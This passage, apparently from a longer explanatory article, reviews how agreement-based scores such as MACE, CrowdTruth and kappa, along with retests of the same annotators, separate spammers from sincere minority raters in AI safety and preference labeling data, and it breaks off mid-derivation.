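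With two labels, the model is simple enough to solve by hand. Let ξ be the probability that an annotator clicks "unsafe" while spamming. The annotator then marks a truly unsafe item unsafe with probability θ + (1 − θ)ξ, and a truly safe item unsafe with probability (1 − θ)ξ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ. In the earlier notation,

θ = α + β − 1

which is the quantity that Raykar and Yu square to get their spammer score. But θ is a probability and can't be negative, so MACE gives a competence of 0 to anyone whose result falls below zero.

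If we again take the majority vote as the true labels and leave out the built-in expectation, M's competence is 0.57 and M's spamming pattern is "always unsafe". Under the model, M is strict because M clicked "unsafe" on 43% of replies without reading them. N, F and R all have a competence of 0. The model treats N as someone who clicks "unsafe" on a random 30% of replies.

The model has no other way to describe M or N, because it assumes that anyone who tries will give the true label. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, but they chose it to keep the model small. They note that earlier models used extra parameters to represent the biases of dutiful annotators. Dawid and Skene's method has those parameters and would record M as someone who catches every unsafe reply and also flags some safe ones.

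Hovy and colleagues, who designed MACE, stress that it keeps every annotator and weights their answers differently, although they also suggest using the competence scores to decide whom to invite back and whom to block. Fleisig and colleagues cite a dataset whose builders excluded annotators below a chosen competence score.

### CrowdTruth: allowing for unclear items

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, start from an objection to all of this. If an item is ambiguous, careful people will disagree about it, and a score should not hold that against them. CrowdTruth therefore scores annotators, items and labels together, and lets each score affect the others. An annotator's worker quality score is the product of two kinds of agreement:

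worker quality = worker-worker agreement × worker-unit agreement

Worker-worker agreement is an annotator's average agreement with each of the other people who labeled the same items. Worker-unit agreement compares the annotator's answer on each item with the sum of everyone else's answers. If *s* of the others gave the same label and *d* gave the other label, the similarity is s / √(s² + d²), before any weighting for the quality of the labels. On reply 6, only N agrees with M's "unsafe" label and five people say "safe", so M scores 1/√26, or about 0.20. On reply 1, the others split three to three, and M scores 0.71.

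Both averages give more weight to items on which people agree, and worker-worker agreement also gives more weight to better annotators. The calculation starts with every quality score at 1 and repeats until the scores settle. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item whose ten labels split evenly. The item gets a low quality score, so disagreeing about it lowers the workers' scores less.

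On the panel, reply 4 (three "unsafe", four "safe") starts with a weight of 0.43, and reply 10, on which everyone agrees, starts with a weight of 1. Giving disputed replies less weight raises the scores of M and N slightly, but not enough to change who scores lowest. The table shows the CrowdTruth scores after the first pass alongside the other scores.

| Annotator | Matches with majority | Kappa with majority | Average pairwise kappa | MACE competence | CrowdTruth, first pass |
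|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| M (careful, stricter) | 7 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| F (fixed spammer) | 7 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| R (random spammer) | 5 of 10 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| N (sincere, sees harm elsewhere) | 4 of 10 | −0.43 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

M and F start with equal scores in the last column. F moves ahead in later passes because CrowdTruth also gives less weight to labels that people rarely choose together, and "unsafe" is one of those labels on this panel. N and R remain the lowest.

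CrowdTruth makes little allowance for ambiguity when the minority is small, which matters more on real projects than on a panel of seven. It measures how unclear an item is by how much annotators disagree about it, so the rarer an opinion is, the closer its holder comes to the full penalty. When one person in 20 dissents, the item still starts with a weight of 0.90.

### The premises behind the scores

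Why should agreement with other people show that somebody is doing good work? The argument needs three premises: each item has one correct label, annotators make their mistakes independently of one another, and most annotators are competent. Suppose all three hold on a task with two labels. If your accuracy is p and a colleague's is q, the two of you agree whenever you are both right or both wrong:

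agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

As long as q is more than one half, agreement rises with p, so ranking annotators by agreement also ranks them by accuracy. If colleagues are right 80% of the time, an annotator who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of items, and one who clicks at random will agree on 50%.

The competence premise keeps 2q − 1 positive. If most annotators are wrong more often than right, the ranking reverses. This is probably rare, and the better methods can handle a lot of spam. Hovy and colleagues simulated pools of 20 annotators in which ten or fewer were good, meaning right 95% of the time, and the rest chose labels at random or always chose the same one. MACE recovered the correct labels with fewer good annotators than majority voting needed. It generally handled random annotators more easily than those who always chose the same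 label.

The assumption that annotators make errors independently is less likely to hold. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project on finding names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names and so agreed on wrong answers. The same problem occurs in safety data, as with the slur that only one annotator recognises. More data won't help, because the annotators who don't recognise the slur all make the same mistake.

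The assumption that each item has one correct label fails on opinion tasks. If the question is whether an annotator personally finds a reply harmful, p has no meaning, and agreement measures how close a person's views are to the prevailing ones. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a model without this assumption. It notes that the older methods treat any departure from the consensus as a mistake and are likely to lose groups who systematically disagree. The independence assumption also fails, because people who share an opinion dissent on the same items.

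How much damage this does depends on how many replies are disputed. Suppose 70% of careful annotators consider a certain kind of reply safe, 30% consider it harmful, and they all agree about everything else. On the disputed replies, a careful annotator in the minority agrees with a randomly chosen careful colleague 30% of the time, while someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. But the minority annotator agrees with careful colleagues on every undisputed reply, so their overall agreement rate is lower than the random clicker's only if more than about 71% of replies are disputed.

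A fixed spammer, who gives the same answer every time, needs far fewer disputed replies than a random clicker to outscore a careful annotator in the minority. If 90% of the undisputed replies are "safe", someone who always answers "safe" scores higher than the minority annotator once more than a fifth of replies are disputed. When most items are clear-cut, an agreement score should therefore rank the minority annotator above a random clicker, but it may still rank them below a fixed spammer. In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, pairwise kappa and CrowdTruth struggled to catch simulated fixed spammers.

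### Where the scores work well

MACE and Dawid and Skene's model were not built to survey opinions, but they work as intended on questions that have a correct answer. Hovy and colleagues used three existing datasets with expert labels: whether one sentence follows from another (800 items, 164 annotators), which of two events came first (462 items, 76 annotators) and which sense a word has in a sentence (177 items, 34 annotators). They measured how closely each score correlated with the share of items an annotator had got right, where 1 would be a perfect match.

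| Score | Sentence follows | Order of events | Word sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average pairwise kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Kappa did very poorly on the word-sense task because nearly all the annotators correctly gave the same few labels. MACE did well there because of its prior assumption that annotators either try or don't. Without that assumption, its correlation was 0.44.

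The labels themselves improved less. Majority voting was already right on 90%, 93% and 99% of items in the three datasets, and MACE reached 93%, 94% and 99%. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) found a larger gain on labels from an online game in which players classify phrases, for example by whether they introduce something new to the text. A few skilled players had supplied most of the labels, and many weaker players had supplied the rest. Majority voting was right on 88% of items there, MACE on 93% and Dawid and Skene's model on 94%.

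The game also supplied a list of players who had confessed to spamming, which is very unusual. Paun and colleagues examined one who had marked almost every phrase as introducing something new, the most common answer in the data. MACE gave this player a competence of 0 and correctly identified the habit. It gave a player from a list of good contributors 0.92. Accuracy would have been a poorer guide, since a spammer who always picks the most common answer can be right quite often. The median accuracy among the seven confessed spammers was 55%, and the best scored considerably higher. Paun and colleagues conclude that poor accuracy alone is not a good sign of spam.

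That success should carry over to the parts of safety and preference work that have a checkable answer, such as whether a response contains working code or states a false date. It gives much less reason to trust the same score on whether a joke is offensive. MACE also lets a developer leave out the items with the least certain labels, measured by label entropy (how evenly the estimated probability is spread over the possible labels). Leaving out the least certain 10% raised accuracy on the sentence task from 93% to 96%. On an opinion task, the items with the highest entropy would tend to be the ones people disagree about, so leaving them out would discard that disagreement.

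### How often developers do this

Fleisig and colleagues call filtering by labeling behavior "common practice" and cite *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024), a survey of 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Its figures are lower than that phrase suggests. Of the 314 papers that reported human annotation or validation, only 13% reported removing annotators for any reason, and 9% reported filtering items by agreement. About half reported an agreement statistic, but mostly to show that the finished data were good.

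Among the papers that could have combined several labels into one, 34% used majority voting, and 46% did not make their method clear. Two papers used Dawid and Skene's model, and one used MACE, but only to filter out spammers during annotation. So the statistical methods that researchers have studied most closely were rarely used for these datasets, and minority opinions are more likely to have been lost from published data through majority voting than through the removal of the annotators who held them. Klie and colleagues advise developers to find out why people disagreed before filtering anything by agreement.

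The true rate of removal could well be higher. Klie and colleagues could count only what the papers disclosed, and 45% of those with human annotation mentioned no step to improve poor labels. They also took their papers from leading language-technology venues, and expect practices there to be better than in the field as a whole. One member of the team classified all the papers, rechecking them several times, so the survey has no inter-annotator agreement for its own classifications. It doesn't cover the private preference data that companies collect for their chatbots, and the people who screen annotators for that data rarely publish their methods.

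## What agreement-based filters removed when tested

To test whether a filter removes spammers or dissenters, a researcher needs opinion data in which someone has already identified the spammers by other means. Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation*. One is DICES-350, whose 123 raters include 19 whom its creators rejected for low-quality work. The other is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about their experience of the work. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) ran the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its questions, all on a seven-point scale, and counted 40 respondents as spammers.

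They scored every annotator by MACE competence, CrowdTruth worker quality and average pairwise kappa. For each score, they removed the lowest-ranked annotator, then the lowest two, and so on, and tracked how the data changed. As a control, they also removed annotators at random.

### What the team measured

Accuracy of spam classification is the share of annotators whom the filter handles correctly, by removing a spammer or keeping someone who isn't one. The other four measures describe the labels that remain:

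- Label entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of annotators who gave each label. The team calculated it for each item and averaged the results.
- Standard deviation measures the spread of all the labels in the dataset pooled together.
- Mean absolute error is the gap between an item's average label among the people kept and its average among the true non-spammers, again averaged over items.
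- KL divergence compares the same two groups by their whole distribution of labels. It is Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a label's share among the people kept and q its share among the non-spammers, and it is zero when the distributions match.

In the invented panel, CrowdTruth gives its lowest scores to N, who is sincere, and R, who clicks at random. A perfect filter would remove the two spammers, F and R. The table counts "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0.

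| | All seven kept | N and R removed | F and R removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share "unsafe" on reply 4 | 43% | 20% | 40% |
| Entropy of reply 4 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation, all replies | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Error in the average for reply 4 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 |
| KL divergence for reply 4 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0 |

With nobody removed, the two spammers distort the average for reply 4 by only 0.03, because one says "safe" and the other "unsafe". The bad filter makes the distortion about seven times larger. The standard deviation barely reflects this, because it mixes disagreement about a reply with differences between replies. Entropy falls under the bad filter, but it also falls slightly under the perfect filter, because R's random click had added to the spread. A drop in entropy is therefore evidence of harm only if the labels also move away from those of the non-spammers.

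### Why removing nobody is hard to beat

A developer who removes nobody from DICES-350 classifies all 104 non-spammers correctly and all 19 spammers wrongly, for an accuracy of 104/123, or 84.6%. If a filter removes k people and s of them are spammers, it gains s correct decisions and loses k − s:

correct decisions = 104 + s − (k − s) = 104 + 2s − k

Suppose the filter removes 19 people, nine of them spammers. Random removal would catch about three spammers, so the filter does three times better than chance. But it also removes ten people who did the work, so its accuracy is 103/123, or 83.7%, slightly worse than removing no one. A filter is more accurate than removing no one only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

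This is a demanding standard, and a developer could reasonably choose another. Under accuracy, removing a careful annotator and keeping a spammer count as equally bad errors. Someone with annotators to spare might accept two wrongful removals for each spammer caught, while someone surveying opinion might not accept even one. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the people wrongly removed held unusual views, so the team needed the other measures.

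### Results on the two datasets

| Measure | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MACE and kappa beat removing nobody until about 10% are gone, and do best at 2–4%; CrowdTruth soon falls below it | No method ever beats removing nobody |
| Entropy | Falls, fastest under CrowdTruth | Falls, fastest under CrowdTruth |
| Standard deviation | Falls under CrowdTruth only | Falls under all three scores |
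| Mean absolute error | Eventually rises, fastest under CrowdTruth | Changes little below 5% removed, then rises |
| KL divergence | Fluctuates widely | Fairly steady, then rises |

Removing annotators at random did not reduce entropy in this way, so the loss of variety came from which annotators were removed and not simply from having fewer of them.

On DICES-350, 2–4% of the annotators is between two and five people. Accuracy fell after that point, so the next people removed were more often non-spammers than spammers. Even if the first five had all been spammers, accuracy would have reached only 88.6%, with 14 spammers still in the data. In the survey, if accuracy never rose above the starting point, at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were not spammers.

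Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers who filter by scores like these should remove fewer than 5% of annotators. That limit is a sensible way to contain the damage, but it leaves most spammers in the data. Spammers made up 15% of the raters in DICES-350 and 19% of the survey respondents. Under the limit, a developer could remove at most six people from DICES-350, leaving at least 13 of its 19 spammers. From the survey, a developer could remove at most ten people, no more than five of them spammers.

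To catch the rest, Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as the time people spend, their record on earlier jobs and questions with known answers. But in Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers said that when a task has a minimum response time, they do other things until it has passed, and 22.4% said a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

### Fixed and random spammers

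Fleisig and colleagues plotted each annotator's score against the entropy of that person's answers, which is zero for someone who always gives the same one. The scores missed so many spammers because most spammers fell well within the normal range on both measures. The spammers who stood out, most clearly on DICES-350, had unusually low entropy. Their answers were less random than those of the people doing the work, because those people's answers changed with the conversations.

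The team then repeated the test with simulated spammers, using random ones and fixed ones, who always gave the dataset's most common answer. All three scores caught random spammers well on both datasets, and accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers, as it should. When the spammers were fixed, MACE identified them perfectly on DICES-350, but every other combination of score and dataset did worse than removing nobody.

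MACE can model a spammer who always gives the same answer, but it failed on the survey because most questions had the same most common answer. If most people choose 5 on nearly every question, MACE estimates that 5 is nearly always the correct answer. It then rates someone who clicks 5 throughout as the most competent respondent and rates people who report a different experience as less competent.

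Fleisig and colleagues blame the poor results of CrowdTruth and kappa on their reliance on agreement, which favors anyone who always gives the most popular answer. On DICES-350, a rater who always answers "safe" would match a randomly chosen rating about 60% of the time, while one who chooses each of the three options equally often would match 33% of the time.

This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than kappa's, because a fixed annotator has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary. The simulation's design may have contributed to kappa's failure. All the fixed spammers gave the same answer, so observed and expected agreement between any two of them are both 1, and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. The spammers' ranking then depends on how the software handles that case. Kappa did about as well as MACE on the real DICES-350 spammers, so its failure on simulated ones shouldn't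 count heavily against it.

### How far to trust the spam labels

The finding that detectable spammers are less random rests mainly on DICES-350, where it is partly circular. One reason Aroyo and colleagues rejected raters was that they gave every conversation the same label. Those raters have zero entropy by definition, so a cluster of low-entropy spammers was likely to appear whatever the rest did.

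The survey avoids this problem, because Huang and colleagues identified spam by reading the answers to compulsory free-text questions. They remark that such respondents might go unnoticed in a rating task, and the filter test supports this. But some respondents may have typed nonsense into the text boxes and still answered the rating questions honestly. Keeping their ratings would then have been correct, even though the test counted it as an error. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spam labels in either dataset could be wrong.

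The survey is also short. With 16 answers, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with less than 3 points with 350 answers. Part of the poor result may therefore come from noisy scores rather than from anything particular to opinions. These caveats don't make the filters work any better for a developer with similar data, but they do make the exact figures, including the 5% limit, a weak guide to other projects.

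More datasets would help, but few are suitable. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and rejected 20. The data on the confessed spammers from the phrase-classifying game are no longer available, and neither is the survey that Gadiraju and colleagues used to classify malicious workers. For three other datasets, the creators had removed only one annotator. Two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, have no record of known spammers, so the test includes no comparisons of chatbot responses. Two members of the team had helped to collect the Mechanical Turk survey. Records of screening are often missing too. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found no clear account of quality checks for 69 of them, about half.

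### Results that point the other way

No later study has repeated the test on other opinion data with real spammers. The closest support comes from simulations by Ivey and colleagues, in which groups of annotators disagreed systematically and MACE's scores correlated at only 0.58 with annotators' true competence.

A more favorable result comes from Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. They add a reliability score, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of a worker preferring A to B becomes

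1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The value of β is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random, and −1 for an "adversarial" worker, who tends to choose the worse item. The method estimates every worker's β and every item's reward together, and it reduces the influence of unreliable workers without removing them.

The main test used 250,249 judgements from 4,091 workers about which of two people in photographs was older. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44.4% of the workforce. Their method and two similar ones held up best, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate. Without the added spammers, their method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order and the ordinary model 79.0%. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove poor workers, which may explain why the difference was so small.

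This is good evidence that comparisons with a correct answer can remain reliable despite a lot of spam. It also suggests that fixed spammers may do less harm in preference data than in safety data. In a comparison, a fixed spammer always picks the item on the same side. If the developer shuffles the positions, those choices are unrelated to the items, so the spammer is effectively random, and agreement scores catch random spammers well. Shuffling doesn't randomize the labels of someone who marks every reply "safe", because "safe" means the same thing wherever it appears on the screen.

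The method is riskier for minority opinions. Suppose most people prefer direct responses and one annotator consistently prefers cautious ones. The best-fitting β for that annotator is negative, so the model reverses their votes, just as Raykar and Yu's algorithm would reverse N's labels. Removing the annotator would at least not add votes for direct responses.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports success with a simple agreement filter on political text. Eight Mechanical Turk workers labeled each Reddit post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. When two batches of 1,000 posts showed low agreement, the researchers checked the work and found several prolific workers who appeared not to be reading the posts. They removed everyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, then had the posts labeled again. Average agreement with the majority label rose from 0.746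 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other.

Those averages cover only posts on which at least five of the eight workers agreed, and the share of posts without that much agreement also grew, from 27.5% to 34.3% and from 56.7% to 67.5%. Across all posts, the improvement was smaller, from 0.671 to 0.757 and from 0.597 to 0.716. Any filter that removes outliers would produce some of that improvement.

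The 25% cutoff would miss the usual kinds of spammer. A worker who clicks evenly among three options matches the majority about 33% of the time and stays. In the finished dataset, 77.9% of posts are labeled "neither", so a worker who always chose that answer would match most labels and could even join the list of trusted workers, which required 50%. To score below 25%, a worker has to choose support or opposition for many posts where most people see neither. That worker may be clicking carelessly on the rarer options, as the researchers concluded, or may be noticing sarcasm that others miss.

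Some developers remove far more than 5%. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) collected ratings of computer-generated images of people wearing clothes. It excluded annotators who failed simple test questions, gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. These rules cut 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412, a loss of 58%. The identical-answer rule covers the fixed spammers whom agreement scores tend to miss. But the disagreement rule would still exclude a person with unusual taste who passed every other check.

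*PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI-generated videos obey the laws of physics, uses disagreement more cautiously. It measured how far each annotator's scores were from other people's, but did not remove anyone for distance alone, because honest annotators can be stricter or more lenient. To be removed, an annotator also had to show another warning sign, such as giving identical scores on every question about a video or never pressing play. On the panel, a rule like this would protect both M and N, as long as they showed no such signs.

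*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced a safety dataset for AI-generated images, went further and left agreement with other people out of its screening rules. It flagged raters for failed attention checks, short working times, few comments, inconsistent answers or more than 35 "not harmful" answers in a session of about 55 images. The last rule targets people who click "not harmful" throughout, but it could also catch sincere raters who are hard to offend. Reviewers therefore read each flagged person's answers before deciding whether to remove them, and thoughtful comments could be enough to keep someone in.

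## Asking the same annotator again: how stable are individual labels?

Intra-annotator agreement compares the labels an annotator gives the same item on different occasions. Someone who is alone in finding a reply harmful can still score well by finding it harmful every time, whereas an unusual opinion usually lowers scores that measure agreement with other people.

Survey researchers have made such comparisons for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites a 1964 study by Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no settled opinion.

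### Designing a retest

For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the score is the share of repeated items that the annotator labels the same way both times. On a scale from 0 to 100, even careful people rarely give the same number twice, so a developer can count answers within a set distance, such as 15 points, as matches, or correlate the two rounds. Allowing any tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a small retest in which people rated pairs of chatbot responses for similarity on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. That is a good result, but random ratings would fall within one point 52% of the time.

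*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, drawn at random from every type of content, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This is cheap on a large project. If five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. It works less well for annotators who label few items, because 8% comes to 15 repeats only after about 190 items. Someone who labels 50 would have to label almost a third of them twice.

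The wait between rounds matters because annotators may remember their first answer. *Consistency is Key* looked for guidance in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and in September 2022 found only 56 papers out of more than 80,000 that reported intra-annotator agreement. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and just one was about abusive language. Fifteen did not give enough detail to work out the wait, and most of the others repeated items within a single session.

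Two of the 56 papers had compared different waits. In one, annotators matched words between translated texts, and their consistency fell steadily over one week, two weeks and a month. In the other, people rated texts again after a few minutes to a few days, and were less consistent after longer waits. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, waited two to eight weeks and saw no further decline within that range, although they had only 22 annotators. Two weeks therefore looks like a sensible minimum where the project allows it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends separate sessions but allows a gap of 20 other items instead, which probably makes people look more stable than they are. Very long waits have the opposite problem, since annotators may have changed their minds.

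The order of the options also affects the score. A spammer who always chooses the response on the left gets 100% if the developer repeats each pair in its original layout, and 0% if the developer swaps the two responses. A random clicker gets about 50% either way. A careful annotator who leans slightly toward the left will also choose a different response on some close pairs after a swap. A developer can estimate that lean separately by repeating half the pairs in their original layout and half with the responses swapped.

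For a hate speech task, Abercrombie and colleagues shuffled the positions of the answers "hateful" and "not hateful". Shuffling exposes annotators who always click the same spot, but a spammer who always chooses "not hateful" still gets a perfect consistency score.

That spammer shows the weakness of the raw percentage. Someone who clicks "safe" on a random 90% of items will match their own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). That person's kappa is about 0, but kappa is undefined for the spammer, whose answer never varies. Both *Consistency is Key* and Abercrombie and colleagues report kappa but use the raw percentage as their main measure, because developers who ask each question only once are in effect assuming that this percentage would be 100.

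### What a repeated answer can identify

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the influences on a label. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, the label depends on

μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ and σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it, so their sum is what the annotator believes the answer is. The other three terms can keep the annotator from expressing that belief. They represent the item's ambiguity (βⱼ), the annotator's habits (ρᵢ), such as being strict or missing subtle cues, and tiredness or distraction at that moment (σᵢⱼₜ).

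Chew and colleagues illustrate the four with invented statements that annotators judge offensive or not. The table's last column covers a separate check, in which annotators review their earlier labels and say whether they stand by them.

| Influence | Example | Same answer when asked again? | Stands by it on review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable interpretation (δ) | Two people disagree about "You're being ridiculous." | Yes | Yes |
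| Habit (ρ) | Someone who considers sarcasm offensive keeps missing it in "Whatever you say, boss." | Yes | No |
| Ambiguous item (β) | Nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sincere. | No, for most people | No |
| Passing noise (σ) | One person slips once on "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | No, for that person | Only the answer that wasn't a slip |

Passing noise, σ, is the only one of the four terms with a *t* in its subscript, so it is the only one that changes between two showings and that repetition measures directly. Stable interpretation and habit both produce the same answer twice. If M, the strict annotator on the invented panel, marks replies 1 to 6 unsafe again two weeks later, the developer learns that M wasn't clicking at random, but not whether M has thought about replies 4 to 6 or marks anything unpleasant as unsafe out of habit.

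An ambiguous item stays the same between showings, but a small shift in the annotator's judgment can change its label. Suppose an annotator's sense of how harmful a reply is varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and they mark the reply unsafe whenever it crosses a fixed threshold. They will repeat their label 96% of the time if the reply is normally 2 units from the threshold, but only 57% of the time if it is half a unit away. The annotator is equally careful in both cases. A low repeat rate may therefore reflect a batch with many borderline items, or a personal threshold that falls where most items lie on the scale.

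A developer can separate ambiguity from passing noise by checking whether many annotators change their labels on the same item. Separating interpretation from habit takes something like the review in the last column. Chew and colleagues had data close to this from a project in which four annotators labeled whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

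By the model's estimate, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation above the average would reject about 21%, and one standard deviation below, about 2%. The choice of item made almost no difference. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Reading their own explanation may also have persuaded people that they had been right, so the 7% is not comparable with the share of labels that people change when they simply answer again.

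An annotator can also give the same wrong answer every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. That person will pass any retest. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models. People judged the contributions of 50 research papers twice, section by section, and their two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.891. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.952 on the same papers, but the paper warns that a model can be this consistent while repeating the same bias. An annotator who secretly used a chatbot might therefore look more reliable on a retest than one who did the work honestly.

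Chew and colleagues warn that the influences become hard to separate when there are few annotators, few repeats or little overlap in the items they label. Most preference data have no repeats, so a developer cannot tell a person's stable reading of an item from a one-time mistake.

### The reliability-stability matrix

*Consistency is Key* sets out a four-cell matrix that combines agreement between annotators, which it calls "reliability", and annotators' agreement with themselves, which it calls "stability". A developer can place a single item or a whole dataset in one of the cells.

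| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their own answers** | Different but stable perspectives: a subjective item | A straightforward item and good data |
| **They change their own answers** | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in society's values |

The top-left cell matters most for minority opinions. If two people disagree about a reply and each gives the same answer two weeks later, the disagreement probably isn't due to carelessness or to an item too vague for anyone to judge. The bottom-right cell should be rare, because people who keep changing their answers will seldom agree with each other except by chance. *Consistency is Key* suggests that it might result from mass random spamming, or from an event such as the #MeToo movement that shifts a whole population's views between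 rounds.

Even in theory, the matrix puts ambiguous items and poor work in the same cell, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to rewrite the question or look more closely at the annotators. The top-left cell also combines sincere dissenters, annotators who consistently misread the rules, and fixed spammers who disagree with everyone else.

To test the idea, the team chose 50 items from each of four existing datasets and recruited crowdworkers in the United States with perfect approval records on the platform. Two of the tasks, labeling offensiveness and sentiment (positive, negative or neither), are usually considered subjective. The other two, entailment and anaphora, are usually considered objective. In the entailment task, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decide whether an expression refers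 to anything. Of the 30 people who began, 16 labeled everything twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with oneself | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

People changed about a quarter of their answers when asked again. The team had deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for an ordinary batch. The results also contradicted the expectation that the social tasks would be more subjective than the linguistic ones. Entailment, a linguistic task that was supposed to be objective, had by far the largest gap between the two kinds of agreement, so people's stable differences mattered most there.

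The average kappa was 0.23 for agreement with oneself and 0.04 for agreement with others. These values look alarming mainly because the team calculated kappa separately for each item. For a single item, the agreement expected by chance is roughly how often two different people agree about it. Putting the overall averages for self-agreement and agreement with others into the formula gives (0.742 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or 0.23. Calculated this way, kappa measures how much better people match themselves than they match others, and it is only weak evidence of how careful they were.

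*Consistency is Key* provides no evidence that a developer can use the matrix to tell subjectivity from ambiguity. To validate the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers labeled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, settling their differences in discussion with a third. If the matrix worked, the subjective items should have had stable labels and the ambiguous ones unstable labels. The team found no significant relationship between the researchers' categories and either kind of agreement (p = 0.26).

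This doesn't show that the matrix is wrong either, because the two researchers' judgments were a poor standard to test it against. Before their discussion, their kappa was 0.47 on entailment, 0.26 on offensive language, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on anaphora, so on the last two tasks they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Also, with 16 people per item, an item's stability score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to put many items in the wrong cell.

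In Chew and colleagues' model, the odds that annotators would reject their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on clear ones. This raises a further doubt about the matrix, which implies that people should be less sure of their labels on ambiguous items. The evidence is weak, because the two studies measured different things and Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the annotation patterns themselves. But it suggests that people can read a vague item in their own way and stick to that reading, which would put the item in the "subjective" cell.

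### How much of the disagreement is a change of mind

For their hate speech study, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited 30 people who spoke German as a first language and English as a second. The participants labeled 96 short texts, half in each language, using a brief definition of hateful language. In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished, and the team analyzed the 22 who also passed all eight attention checks, which were clear-cut examples of hate speech.

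On average, these 22 people gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), almost the same as in the four tasks in *Consistency is Key*. People were no less consistent when the language changed, repeating 76.9% of their answers compared with 72.3% when it stayed the same. Including the people who had failed an attention check gave comparable results, so the kind of inattention these checks detect doesn't explain the instability.

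Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time, about 10 points less often than annotators agreed with themselves. A little algebra shows what that gap means. Suppose annotator *i* calls a text hateful with probability pᵢ each time they see it. They agree with themselves with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², and with annotator *k* with probability pᵢpₖ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pₖ). Averaged over a large group,

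self-agreement − agreement with others = 2 × the variance of p

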